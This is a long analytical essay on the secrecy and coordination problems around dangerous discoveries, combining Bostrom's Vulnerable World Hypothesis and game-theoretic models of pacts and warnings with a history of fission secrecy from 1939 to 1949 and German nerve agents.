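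It is also unclear who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to act excludes everyone who chose not to develop the capability because they thought it too dangerous, which makes a decision to act more likely. Including everyone affected is fairer but much harder to organise. A government that intends to go ahead whatever the result can still take part and influence the others.

Requiring unanimous consent creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic party can then block something good. This matters for treaties that come into force only when every signatory has ratified them.

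### When threats of retaliation stop working

Deterrence works only on potential attackers who expect the victim to identify them and who care about retaliation. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 from retaliation. It holds back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20%. When only one rival has the weapon, the victim knows whom to blame. With 100 possible culprits and little evidence, the chance of retaliation could easily be below 20%, and a victim that guessed might attack an innocent country. Better evidence about the source of an attack can restore deterrence, except against people who don't mind dying.

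Bostrom uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for people who would help to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in a million would use an easily made city-destroying weapon despite certain arrest, a world of 8 billion would have about 8,000 such people. Bostrom gives no measurement of this rate, but notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

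In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom sets out the hypothesis that continued technological progress will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes in secret, no global body can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should confidently reject it.

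The number of holders the world can tolerate depends on how much damage each can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of dangerous people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows whether causing devastation with a new technology would take one such person or many thousands. Halving the group helps only if the number needed falls between the group's old size and its new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, so if each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the number needed, the chance that it falls there is about 10% when the uncertainty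 spans three ranges and 5% when it spans six.

States pose a different problem because they may attack without wanting destruction. Nuclear deterrence became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each superpower could expect to have enough weapons left after a first strike to retaliate. Missile submarines were especially useful because they were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Each side might then strike first for fear that the other was about to, even if both preferred peace.

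Bostrom's general remedies are policing that can stop an attack while someone is still preparing it and much stronger global governance. In one scenario, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom acknowledges that it could entrench a dictatorship and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh that risk. But such a system would take years to build, and the first attack could come hours or days after a release, so waiting for clear proof of the danger might mean acting too late.

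In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. Totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise people, so intrusive surveillance could create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. The Ye Wenjie effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but Bostrom's argument does need an estimate of how surveillance would change people's motives. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance so that governments could steer research away from the dangerous ones, though attackers might use the same map to find them.

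A reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions the wider belief that small groups are becoming more destructive. Its author had not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking, and warned against basing policy on extreme cases. This is a fair challenge to claims about a trend, but it applies less to a sudden release, since past data would not show the effect of a capability nobody yet had.

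### What a public announcement makes possible

A general release can also help rivals restrain one another, because pacts depend on common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which people will join a revolt only if enough others do. A pact can have the same structure. Suppose four governments would each give up a weapon if they were sure that at least three of the four would. They are arranged in a square, and each has spoken privately only to its two neighbours.

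Each government knows that three are willing, itself and its two neighbours, yet none of them acts. None has heard from the government diagonally opposite. If that government were unwilling, the neighbour between them would know of only two willing governments, including itself, and would stay out. No government can therefore count on its neighbours to act. If three of the governments had all spoken to one another, those three could act together. A public declaration by all four would also remove the doubt.

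### Why a private warning may fail

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that private messages can fall short of common knowledge even when almost all of them arrive. Suppose two governments, North and South, each run a promising research programme, and there is a 49% chance that the research is dangerous. If it is safe, both get 2 by continuing. If it is dangerous, both get 2 by halting and 0 by continuing. In either case, a government that halts alone loses 4 and the one that continues gets 0. These payoffs come from the encyclopedia's version of the game.

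Only North can discover the danger. If it does, its computer sends South a warning. South's computer automatically confirms receipt, North's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops.

1. If the research is safe, North continues.
2. If South receives nothing, either the research is safe or the warning got lost. The chance that it is safe is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49 × 0.01), or about 99%, so South continues.
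3. If North has sent a warning but received no confirmation, either the warning or the confirmation got lost. The warning is slightly more likely to be the lost one, at 1 / (2 − 0.01), or about 50.3%, because a confirmation could get lost only if the warning had arrived. In that case South continues. Halting is therefore worth at most 0.497 × 2 − 0.503 × 4, or about −1, while continuing is worth 0. North continues.
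4. If South has received the warning but nothing after its confirmation, it is slightly more likely than not that its confirmation got lost. North would then be in the position described in step 3 and would continue, so South continues too.

The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive. After 17 confirmations, both governments know about the danger and each knows that the other knows, but they still continue.

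If they had heard one public warning together, both could halt and get a payoff of 2. The warning would make halting together an equilibrium but would not guarantee it. Both continuing would also be an equilibrium, because neither would want to halt alone.

Private warnings work better between parties who will follow orders. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, consider two generals who must attack together and can communicate only by messengers who may get lost. If both obey a fixed plan, a single message is usually enough. North and South's plan would be for North to halt whenever it found danger and for South to halt on receiving the warning. This would succeed in 99% of dangerous cases. But if North were free to choose, it would be tempted to abandon the plan if no confirmation came, and South would know this.

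Removing the confirmations solves the problem, because a missing confirmation gives the sender reason to doubt that its message arrived. If North sends one warning and expects no answer, it can be 99% sure that South has received it. Halting is then worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4, or 1.94, and both can halt.

Real people might not reason through so many steps. Rubinstein accepted that the result goes against intuition, and the encyclopedia describes several ways to avoid it. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found that the long exchanges break down if messages require money or attention. Harvey Lederman argued that players can coordinate after a few messages if one thinks the other is likely enough to act even when acting seems irrational. Morris and Shin describe *common p-belief*, in which everyone believes something with at least probability *p*, believes with at least probability *p* that everyone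 else does, and so on. In games with a limited number of choices, a high enough *p*, short of certainty, also makes approximate coordination possible.

A pact that allows any degree of restraint may be more fragile. Morris and Shin study a game in which players choose from a continuous range and want to match one another, but the best choice for everyone depends on circumstances. If the circumstances are not common knowledge, the only equilibrium is to make the same choice whatever the circumstances, even when *p* is very close to 1. A simple rule, such as no tests at all, may therefore hold despite doubts that would cause a rule that varied with the danger to fail.

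Talking to rivals in groups may not fix the problem either. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that it can persist when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. Separate briefings for allies could therefore leave each group unsure what the others know. A public warning avoids this if everyone hears it, understands it and expects the others to have done so, and it can work without revealing the method.

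### Catching a cheat in time

Agreeing to stop is easier than keeping to the agreement. Suppose two parties choose each round whether to show restraint or to race. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, racing is better whatever the other does. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, which uses these payoffs, explains that restraint also fails over any number of rounds known in advance. Neither party has a reason to show restraint in the last round, so neither has a reason to do so in the round before, and so on back to the first.

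With no known last round, the threat of future racing can support restraint. A *discount factor* of 0.9 means each party values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. The discount may reflect impatience or a 10% chance each round that the relationship ends. If restraint is worth 3 in each round, lasting restraint is then worth 3 / (1 − 0.9), or 30.

Suppose one party cheats, the other discovers it after *k* rounds, and both race from then on. The cheater gets 5 in each of the first *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth 50 − 40 × 0.9ᵏ. Cheating is therefore worth 14 if it is discovered after one round, 28.7 after six and 30.9 after seven. Keeping the pact is worth 30, so the pact holds only if each party can catch the other within six rounds.

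That limit depends on how patient the parties are and how much they gain by cheating. With a discount factor of 0.95, they can tolerate a delay of 13 rounds, but with 0.8 they can tolerate only three. If cheating yielded 9 per round instead of 5, the limit at a discount factor of 0.9 would fall from six rounds to two.

In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) show that patient players can cooperate even when news about others' choices arrives after random delays. In their strategies, players wait before responding. The wait can stop slow news from causing confusion, but it also gives a cheat more time, so cooperation requires players to care enough about the future.

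Such a pact is harder to keep with more parties. There are more places to inspect, and any party may be too impatient to cooperate. If each is 95% likely to be patient enough, the chance that all are is 90% with two parties but only 36% with twenty. Cheating is also harder to punish. If one small party out of twenty cheats, returning to a general race hurts the nineteen who kept their word, so they may prefer to overlook it. Knowing this, others may cheat too.

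False alarms also make a pact harder to sustain as more parties join. Suppose each party has a 1% chance per round of being wrongly accused, and any accusation ends the pact for good. A pact between two parties has a 98% chance of getting through a round without a false alarm, compared with 82% for a pact among twenty. Since the pact may collapse anyway, each party has less to lose by cheating. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, two parties can now tolerate a detection delay of five rounds, while twenty can tolerate a delay of only two rounds. A more forgiving pact would survive more false alarms, but would also let more real cheating go unpunished.

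## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1949

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process that physicists soon named fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Over the next two years, physicists published some results on whether this was possible and withheld others. The period is close to an experiment on secrecy, though an imperfect one, because most of the published results date from peacetime and most of the withheld ones from wartime.

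### The plan for a pact

The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed the first attempt at secrecy from letters, cables and interviews. Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and one or two other countries. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

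By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Each man thought he was being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris he believed to be working on the same problem, that he might later cable a proposal to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had good reason to think that Columbia would publish first if they waited. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March *Nature* published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

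The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Within days, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea, but said he would accept the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. Decades later, Bostrom and colleagues recommended this kind of deference to the group.

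When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to protect. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, on which a chain reaction depended. The Columbia estimate was about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, a physicist and a friend of Halban's, cabled Szilard's plan to Paris. Scientists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

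Two prominent British physicists quickly backed the plan and expected Nature and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that it would work but went along. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its results, and the editor of the Physical Review joined in. Around 5 April the French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late. Szilard tried again, and Joliot answered that he would publish. George Pegram, the senior physicist whom Columbia had asked to settle the matter, then decided that secrecy was hopeless and released the American papers.

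### Why Paris refused

Joliot's group thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. This was sensible given what anyone then knew, because physicists were imagining bombs made of tons of natural uranium. But Fermi and Bohr thought much the same and had both agreed to keep quiet, so this belief alone does not explain why Joliot's group refused.

Money and credit mattered as well. In an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*Spencer Weart's Interview*, 2018), Weart described the nuclear physicists of the 1930s as friendly rivals who shared ideas and then tried to publish first. French laboratories had struggled for funds through the Depression. Joliot hoped to develop nuclear power for industry, and he might have trouble funding that work if another group overtook his.

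The French also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact. Any laboratory with a strong enough neutron source could break it by publishing. Suppose, using invented values, that the French group assigned 4 to a pact everyone kept, 3 to publishing first, and 0 to waiting while someone else published. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance that all the others stay quiet is above 75%. If six other laboratories decide independently, each must be about 95% likely to stay quiet.

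Szilard's arrangement for recording priority was a good answer to this. If a dated manuscript had made being overtaken worth 2 instead of 0, the necessary chance would have fallen to 50%, or about 89% for each laboratory. But the arrangement would work only if the French believed their funders would care about the date on an unpublished manuscript.

They also knew little about how much support the plan had. As far as they knew, its only backers were two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the pact seem more plausible. Pegram did not know how many laboratories Szilard's friends had already recruited either. Enough people may have been willing to join the pact, but too few of them knew how much support it had.

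On 24 February Science Service, an American news agency, reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which appear seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. On 16 March the agency wrongly described the Paris result as a confirmation of the Washington one. It looked to the French as if the Americans had already told the press the most important fact, and the French cited the February report as the reason the proposal came too late.

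Szilard explained the difference the next day and Joliot still refused, so the error was probably not decisive. Henry DeWolf Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart had the cables and Joliot's papers, so his account deserves more weight. In both accounts, someone appeared to have broken the agreement before it took effect.

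Szilard also argued that Columbia should keep quiet even if Paris did not. The Americans would then know Joliot's results while he would not know theirs, and he would have to agree to keep quiet too. This is good reasoning in a race to build something, but most of the people Szilard needed to persuade were racing for scientific credit, which they would lose by keeping quiet.

### What the published number started

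On 22 April 1939 Nature printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier to achieve than it was. Many physicists now took a chain reaction seriously. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and begin experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth separately wrote to the War Office. The news may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, though Weart is less sure of this.

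Weart judges that the pact came "within an inch of success" and that its failure was disastrous. The first judgment seems right, but the second is harder to establish. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this difficult experiment, so a pact between them would have kept the number out of print for some time, though perhaps not very long. The discovery of fission was public, Nature had already reported that fission released neutrons, and Germany had physicists who could have measured how many. Publication also started the British research that later helped persuade the American government that a bomb was feasible, so a successful pact might have delayed the Allies as much as Germany.

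### The secrets of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States and the Soviet Union were still neutral, and their physicists carried on almost as before. Refugees in America already feared a German bomb, and Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes German physicists who worried increasingly about an American one.

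Szilard began by withholding his own work, the only work he could control. In February 1940 he finished a paper with detailed calculations suggesting that a nuclear reactor using uranium and carbon would probably work. The Physical Review (1940) confirmed by letter that it would hold the manuscript until he released it.

A reactor of this kind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the convenient choice, and the main alternative, heavy water, was extremely scarce. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram eventually asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and he did.

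In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication, partly by falsely implying that there was an official effort to withhold papers. The government's uranium committee had left the matter to the physicists, and an admiral at its April meeting had suggested that they censor themselves.

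On 15 June the Physical Review printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described but had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and their complaints helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a system of review.

Breit proposed censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, which Smyth dates to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. He became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium and wrote to ask journal editors to send him doubtful papers. He sent these to a few colleagues, who decided which were harmless. In an interview with the AIP (*Gregory Breit*, 1975), he recalled describing the subject as isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium. He also recalled leaving Szilard out because some people were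 prejudiced against him. The system had no legal force, but according to Smyth it was very successful.

War explains much of the difference from 1939. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier. But Breit's plan was also better designed. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through a few journals, so he could control publication by persuading a handful of editors, and an author no longer had to trust every rival. He also promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. In early 1941, Physical Review received two papers on the discovery of plutonium, which it published only after the war (APS News, 2024). The delay did not prevent Glenn Seaborg and McMillan from sharing the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that research.

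Withholding Turner's paper did not stop others from having the same idea. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German Army that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for an explosive. By December the British physicist John Cockcroft was suggesting research on plutonium in a letter to a colleague in Washington. Turner's paper, which Weart thought could have been an essential clue for the Germans, would have given them a clearer version of something they worked out themselves within about two months.

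### Did silence about carbon mislead Germany?

The strongest argument for the secrecy of 1940 concerns Fermi's unpublished measurement of neutron absorption in carbon. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured absorption in German graphite, got a much higher figure than Fermi's, and concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator. The German project relied on heavy water and never had enough. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war, and *Piles of piles* (2020) also connects Bothe's measurement with the end of German work on graphite moderators.

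Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, checked this story against the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements. They found that Germany already had Fermi's figure for carbon's neutron absorption. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns in 1939, and Fermi measured 3.0 in April 1940. (Millibarns express how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron.) The close match was almost certainly an accident, since a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Bothe measured 7.5, give or take 1, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8.

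Bothe's sample contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Wilhelm Hanle reported this a few months later, and the Army knew it by February 1942. The Army's reviewers still rejected graphite because they thought it practically impossible to produce carbon any purer. They were probably right for Germany at that time. The United States had found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania and took over a manufacturer's production to make 250 tons of graphite. Germany was short of even ordinary coke, which its steel industry needed.

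The claim is therefore much weaker than it once looked. Publication in the spring of 1940 would have given Bothe a good reason to suspect his sample, and a manager at the company that made the graphite later said it could have supplied a small quantity of purer material that year, but a small quantity would not have been enough to build a reactor. Lowenhaupt notes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that German scientists were only just short of a chain reaction with heavy water when the war ended, despite poor coordination and very little official support. Shortages and low priority probably held Germany back far more than the missing figure did. Park and colleagues do not examine Weart's suggestion that the figure would also have helped Soviet scientists, who at first overlooked carbon too.

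By then the German and American programmes were each keeping their knowledge secret, and they closely duplicated each other's work. Within two weeks of each other, Fermi and Bothe burned graphite samples to measure the impurities in the ash. Both found less absorption than they expected. In each country one scientist suspected that boron was escaping during the burning, and another dismissed the idea.

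### What the silence gave away

In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes undergoes fission spontaneously, and the Physical Review published their report. Ptak, a bookseller who came across it in old volumes, remarks that a paper of such interest then disappeared from public view.

Flerov was in the armed forces when he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one, according to a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. He also wrote to Kurchatov, with calculations and a sketch of a bomb, but got no reply.

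The inference was correct, but the evidence for it was weaker than the story suggests. American physicists were also leaving for other war work, such as radar, and Smyth notes that this soon reduced fission papers almost to nothing. Suppose Flerov had first thought an American bomb project 20% likely, and thought silence 90% likely if there was one and 40% likely if there was not. The silence should then have raised his estimate to 36%. That is enough to justify an investigation, and the Soviet Union had other ways to conduct one.

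American officials had announced the silence publicly. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council were introducing "voluntary censorship" to keep data of military significance from enemies. It added that the Physical Review had shrunk to one issue a month because so much new research was secret. After that, calling uranium "isotopes" did little to hide the subject. To hide a subject, a censor has to let some harmless papers on it appear, and Breit's committee did let a few through.

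Flerov's letter may not have achieved much. The museum's profile *Georgy Flerov* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) leaves open whether Stalin ever saw it, and Soviet spies had by then supplied much better evidence. According to *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), also from the museum, a British government report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the information was so good.

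Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Historians disagree about why. Holloway mentions news of German work on a bomb. A review of his book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Beria for telling Stalin about the British and American plans early that year. An archive's summary of a later letter by Kurchatov attributes the order to both scientists and intelligence reports. Flerov's observation was probably one prompt among several.

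### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say that it was atomic. Truman did not know that Stalin had already learned of the project from his spies. A committee advising Truman had recommended telling Stalin more, including that the Americans knew of the Soviet research. Holloway doubts that more openness would have led to cooperation, but thinks it would have done less damage to relations.

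In May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people for the Soviet bomb project, which employed perhaps 1,000. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August showed the Soviet leaders that the bomb worked and was more destructive than they had expected. Two weeks later, Stalin made building one the state's first priority, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000.

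The Soviet response to Hiroshima is the clearest evidence in this episode that a public demonstration can matter more than a stolen design. Stalin had received secret reports for almost four years and had set up only a laboratory, but once everyone had seen the bomb work, he built an industry with nearly the same technical information. The end of the war with Germany had also freed people and materials, but the expansion planned in May, after the German surrender, was modest.

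Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published Smyth's history, which became known as the Smyth Report. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, explains that the report served to satisfy physicists and journalists, and to show people from the project what they could safely discuss. Smyth described the project's organisation and science in some detail, but left out most of the chemistry of plutonium and was deliberately vague about the design of the bomb.

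Many Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", since Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature. Nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, set out to show that secrecy protected little. In the autumn of 1945 they read the Smyth Report and the prewar literature, gave one another seminars, and wrote a book. One chapter mentioned implosion, which was the principle of the Nagasaki bomb and remained classified until 1951.

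The Pennsylvania group submitted the manuscript to the War Department, whose reviewers realized that asking for only the sensitive sentences to be deleted would confirm which guesses were right. The director of Los Alamos recommended saying nothing about the book. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, insisted that the section on design be removed. The group agreed, but 30 or 40 copies of the original were already in circulation. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb, suspected that the group had tested its ideas in conversation with former Los Alamos staff. If so, the book is weaker evidence of what outsiders could deduce from published sources.

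Groves wanted potential enemies to work out implosion for themselves, but the most important one, the Soviet Union, didn't need to. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarizing Holloway's book, describes how Fuchs had given the Soviet Union key information on implosion and a sketch of the bomb and its important dimensions. From 1945 to 1949 the design was secret from the American public and most countries, but not from the one rival building a bomb at full speed. By November 1950 John Manley (1950), one of the two Los Alamos reviewers of the Pennsylvania chapter, was writing about a committee that doubted whether concealing scientific information could help national security in the long term.

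### Uranium, enrichment and stolen designs

Groves trusted control of raw materials more than secrecy. He believed that uranium was rare, bought up what he could, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. American forces removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany they were about to hand over to the Soviet Union. Groves had also ordered the bombing of a German plant that produced uranium metal.

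The Soviet Union was vulnerable to this. It had mined no uranium ore before 1942, according to *The birth of the uranium gulag*, and in May 1943 a converted factory in Central Asia was producing only four tonnes of concentrate a year. In August 1945, the project's leaders still did not know where they would find enough uranium. Soviet scientists searching Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor.

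The uranium shortage did not last. In 1946 the Soviet Union found large deposits in the part of Germany it occupied, and it supplied the labour to mine them. Of the 600,000 people in the Soviet project in 1951, about half were mining or prospecting for uranium. Once governments wanted uranium badly, it turned out to be much less rare than Groves had thought. Control over the supply of a material may be weakest when it matters most, because a rival that cannot buy the material has the strongest reason to look for more.

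Enrichment was a harder problem. The uranium in a bomb has to contain far more of the rare form, uranium-235, than natural uranium does, and separating out that form takes a large industrial plant. The Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if it had done so earlier, its first bomb would have used uranium and a simpler design. It had to use plutonium instead, and problems shut down its first production reactor for a year.

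Espionage helped most where the Soviet Union could not do its own experiments. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test early on, so they had to learn from Fuchs that it would not work in the simpler bomb design. Kurchatov then chose to copy the American bomb because Stalin wanted one quickly. He did not tell most of his colleagues where this information came from, and they admired his intuition.

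Published research also played a part, though a smaller one. In February 1941, V. A. Maslov wrote to the People's Commissar of Defence to argue for military work on uranium, relying mostly on papers from abroad. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton wrote a paper estimating how much material a bomb would need, but the German invasion stopped them from publishing it. They used a method that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain, and Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should publish it. He and Otto Frisch used the same method in the secret memorandum that showed a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons.

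Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without spies, though more slowly. This is plausible, given how good they were. If he is right, the American government could have delayed a Soviet bomb by at most a few years by guarding the design.

### Four years of monopoly

The United States and the Soviet Union held no substantive talks about the bomb for ten months after Hiroshima, though they agreed in December 1945 that the United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. Negotiations opened in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal.

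The Baruch Plan kept the central idea of Oppenheimer and his colleagues, an international body that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Baruch added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons, then discuss inspection. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because it needed Soviet agreement.

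Each side asked the other to take the risk first. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still held bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up the only bombs in existence without any way to check what the Soviet Union was building. The American offer to release information also gave the Soviets little reason to agree, because Fuchs had already given them the most valuable part of it.

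Perhaps no terms would have worked. According to Holloway, Stalin's two priorities were to build a bomb as fast as possible and to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage from its own. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He did not expect the Americans to attack soon, since their army was going home, and he thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years away. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin even though the United States was still the only country with nuclear weapons. The monopoly gave the United States much less leverage than the weapon's power might suggest.

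The United States also had the classic motive for a preventive attack, because a rival was on its way to ending the American advantage. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control.

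Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war. Many American leaders found it repugnant to start a war without provocation, and the public was tired of fighting. The United States also had few bombs, only nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. A military review in May 1949 concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response. American officials also thought they had time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

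The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Stalin did not announce the test, but an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from it a few days later, and Truman announced it on 23 September. Americans were shocked at how quickly the Soviet Union had caught up. Kurchatov had originally promised the bomb for 1947, so by the Soviet schedule it was two years late.

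## Nerve agents and radar chaff in the Second World War

While the United States was building an atomic bomb, Germany already had a monopoly on nerve agents. These poisons stop the body from controlling its muscles, and a small amount can kill through the lungs or skin. Germany filled thousands of tons of shells and bombs with one of these agents but never used the weapons in battle. During the same war, Britain and Germany each discovered that dropping strips of metal foil from aircraft could confuse radar, and each held back for fear that the other would do the same.

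### What Ambros told Hitler

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for insecticides when he discovered tabun in December 1936 and sarin two years later. According to von Hippel (2022), the German High Command ordered a tabun factory in 1939, and it began production in 1942.

The Allies had some hints of this. The U.S. War Department's *Nerve Gas* (1942), an item in an intelligence bulletin, mentioned persistent rumours that Germany had used such a gas in Russia. American chemists knew of no practical agent that fitted the description, but they kept investigating. The British had a better lead, according to *Weapons of Fear*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of Jonathan Tucker's history *War of Nerves*. British intelligence in North Africa sent home a detailed report on the interrogation of a German officer with personal knowledge of the programme. British officials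 did not act on the report, although they were developing a weaker agent of their own.

On 15 May 1943, a few months after the German defeat at Stalingrad, Hitler discussed gas with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and Otto Ambros, IG Farben's expert on chemical weapons. Ambros described the meeting after the war in testimony to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. He said he told Hitler that production of most gases was less than half of what the General Staff wanted, and that some other countries could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros answered that he had good reason to think tabun was known abroad, because it had been publicised as early as 1902. He added that sarin had appeared in patents, and that if Germany used these gases, other countries would soon copy them and make much larger quantities.

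Ambros was wrong that the Allies knew about tabun, but his warning that they could copy it did not depend on that. A sole holder that uses a chemical weapon leaves victims and unexploded shells for enemy chemists to examine. He may have exaggerated how soon the Allies could do so, since Germany had needed about three years from ordering a factory to running one.

In the race models, a party that believes it has a close rival tends to hurry. Ambros's claim encouraged restraint instead, because Germany had already finished the weapon and only had to decide whether to use it, and a rival that also had it could retaliate in kind.

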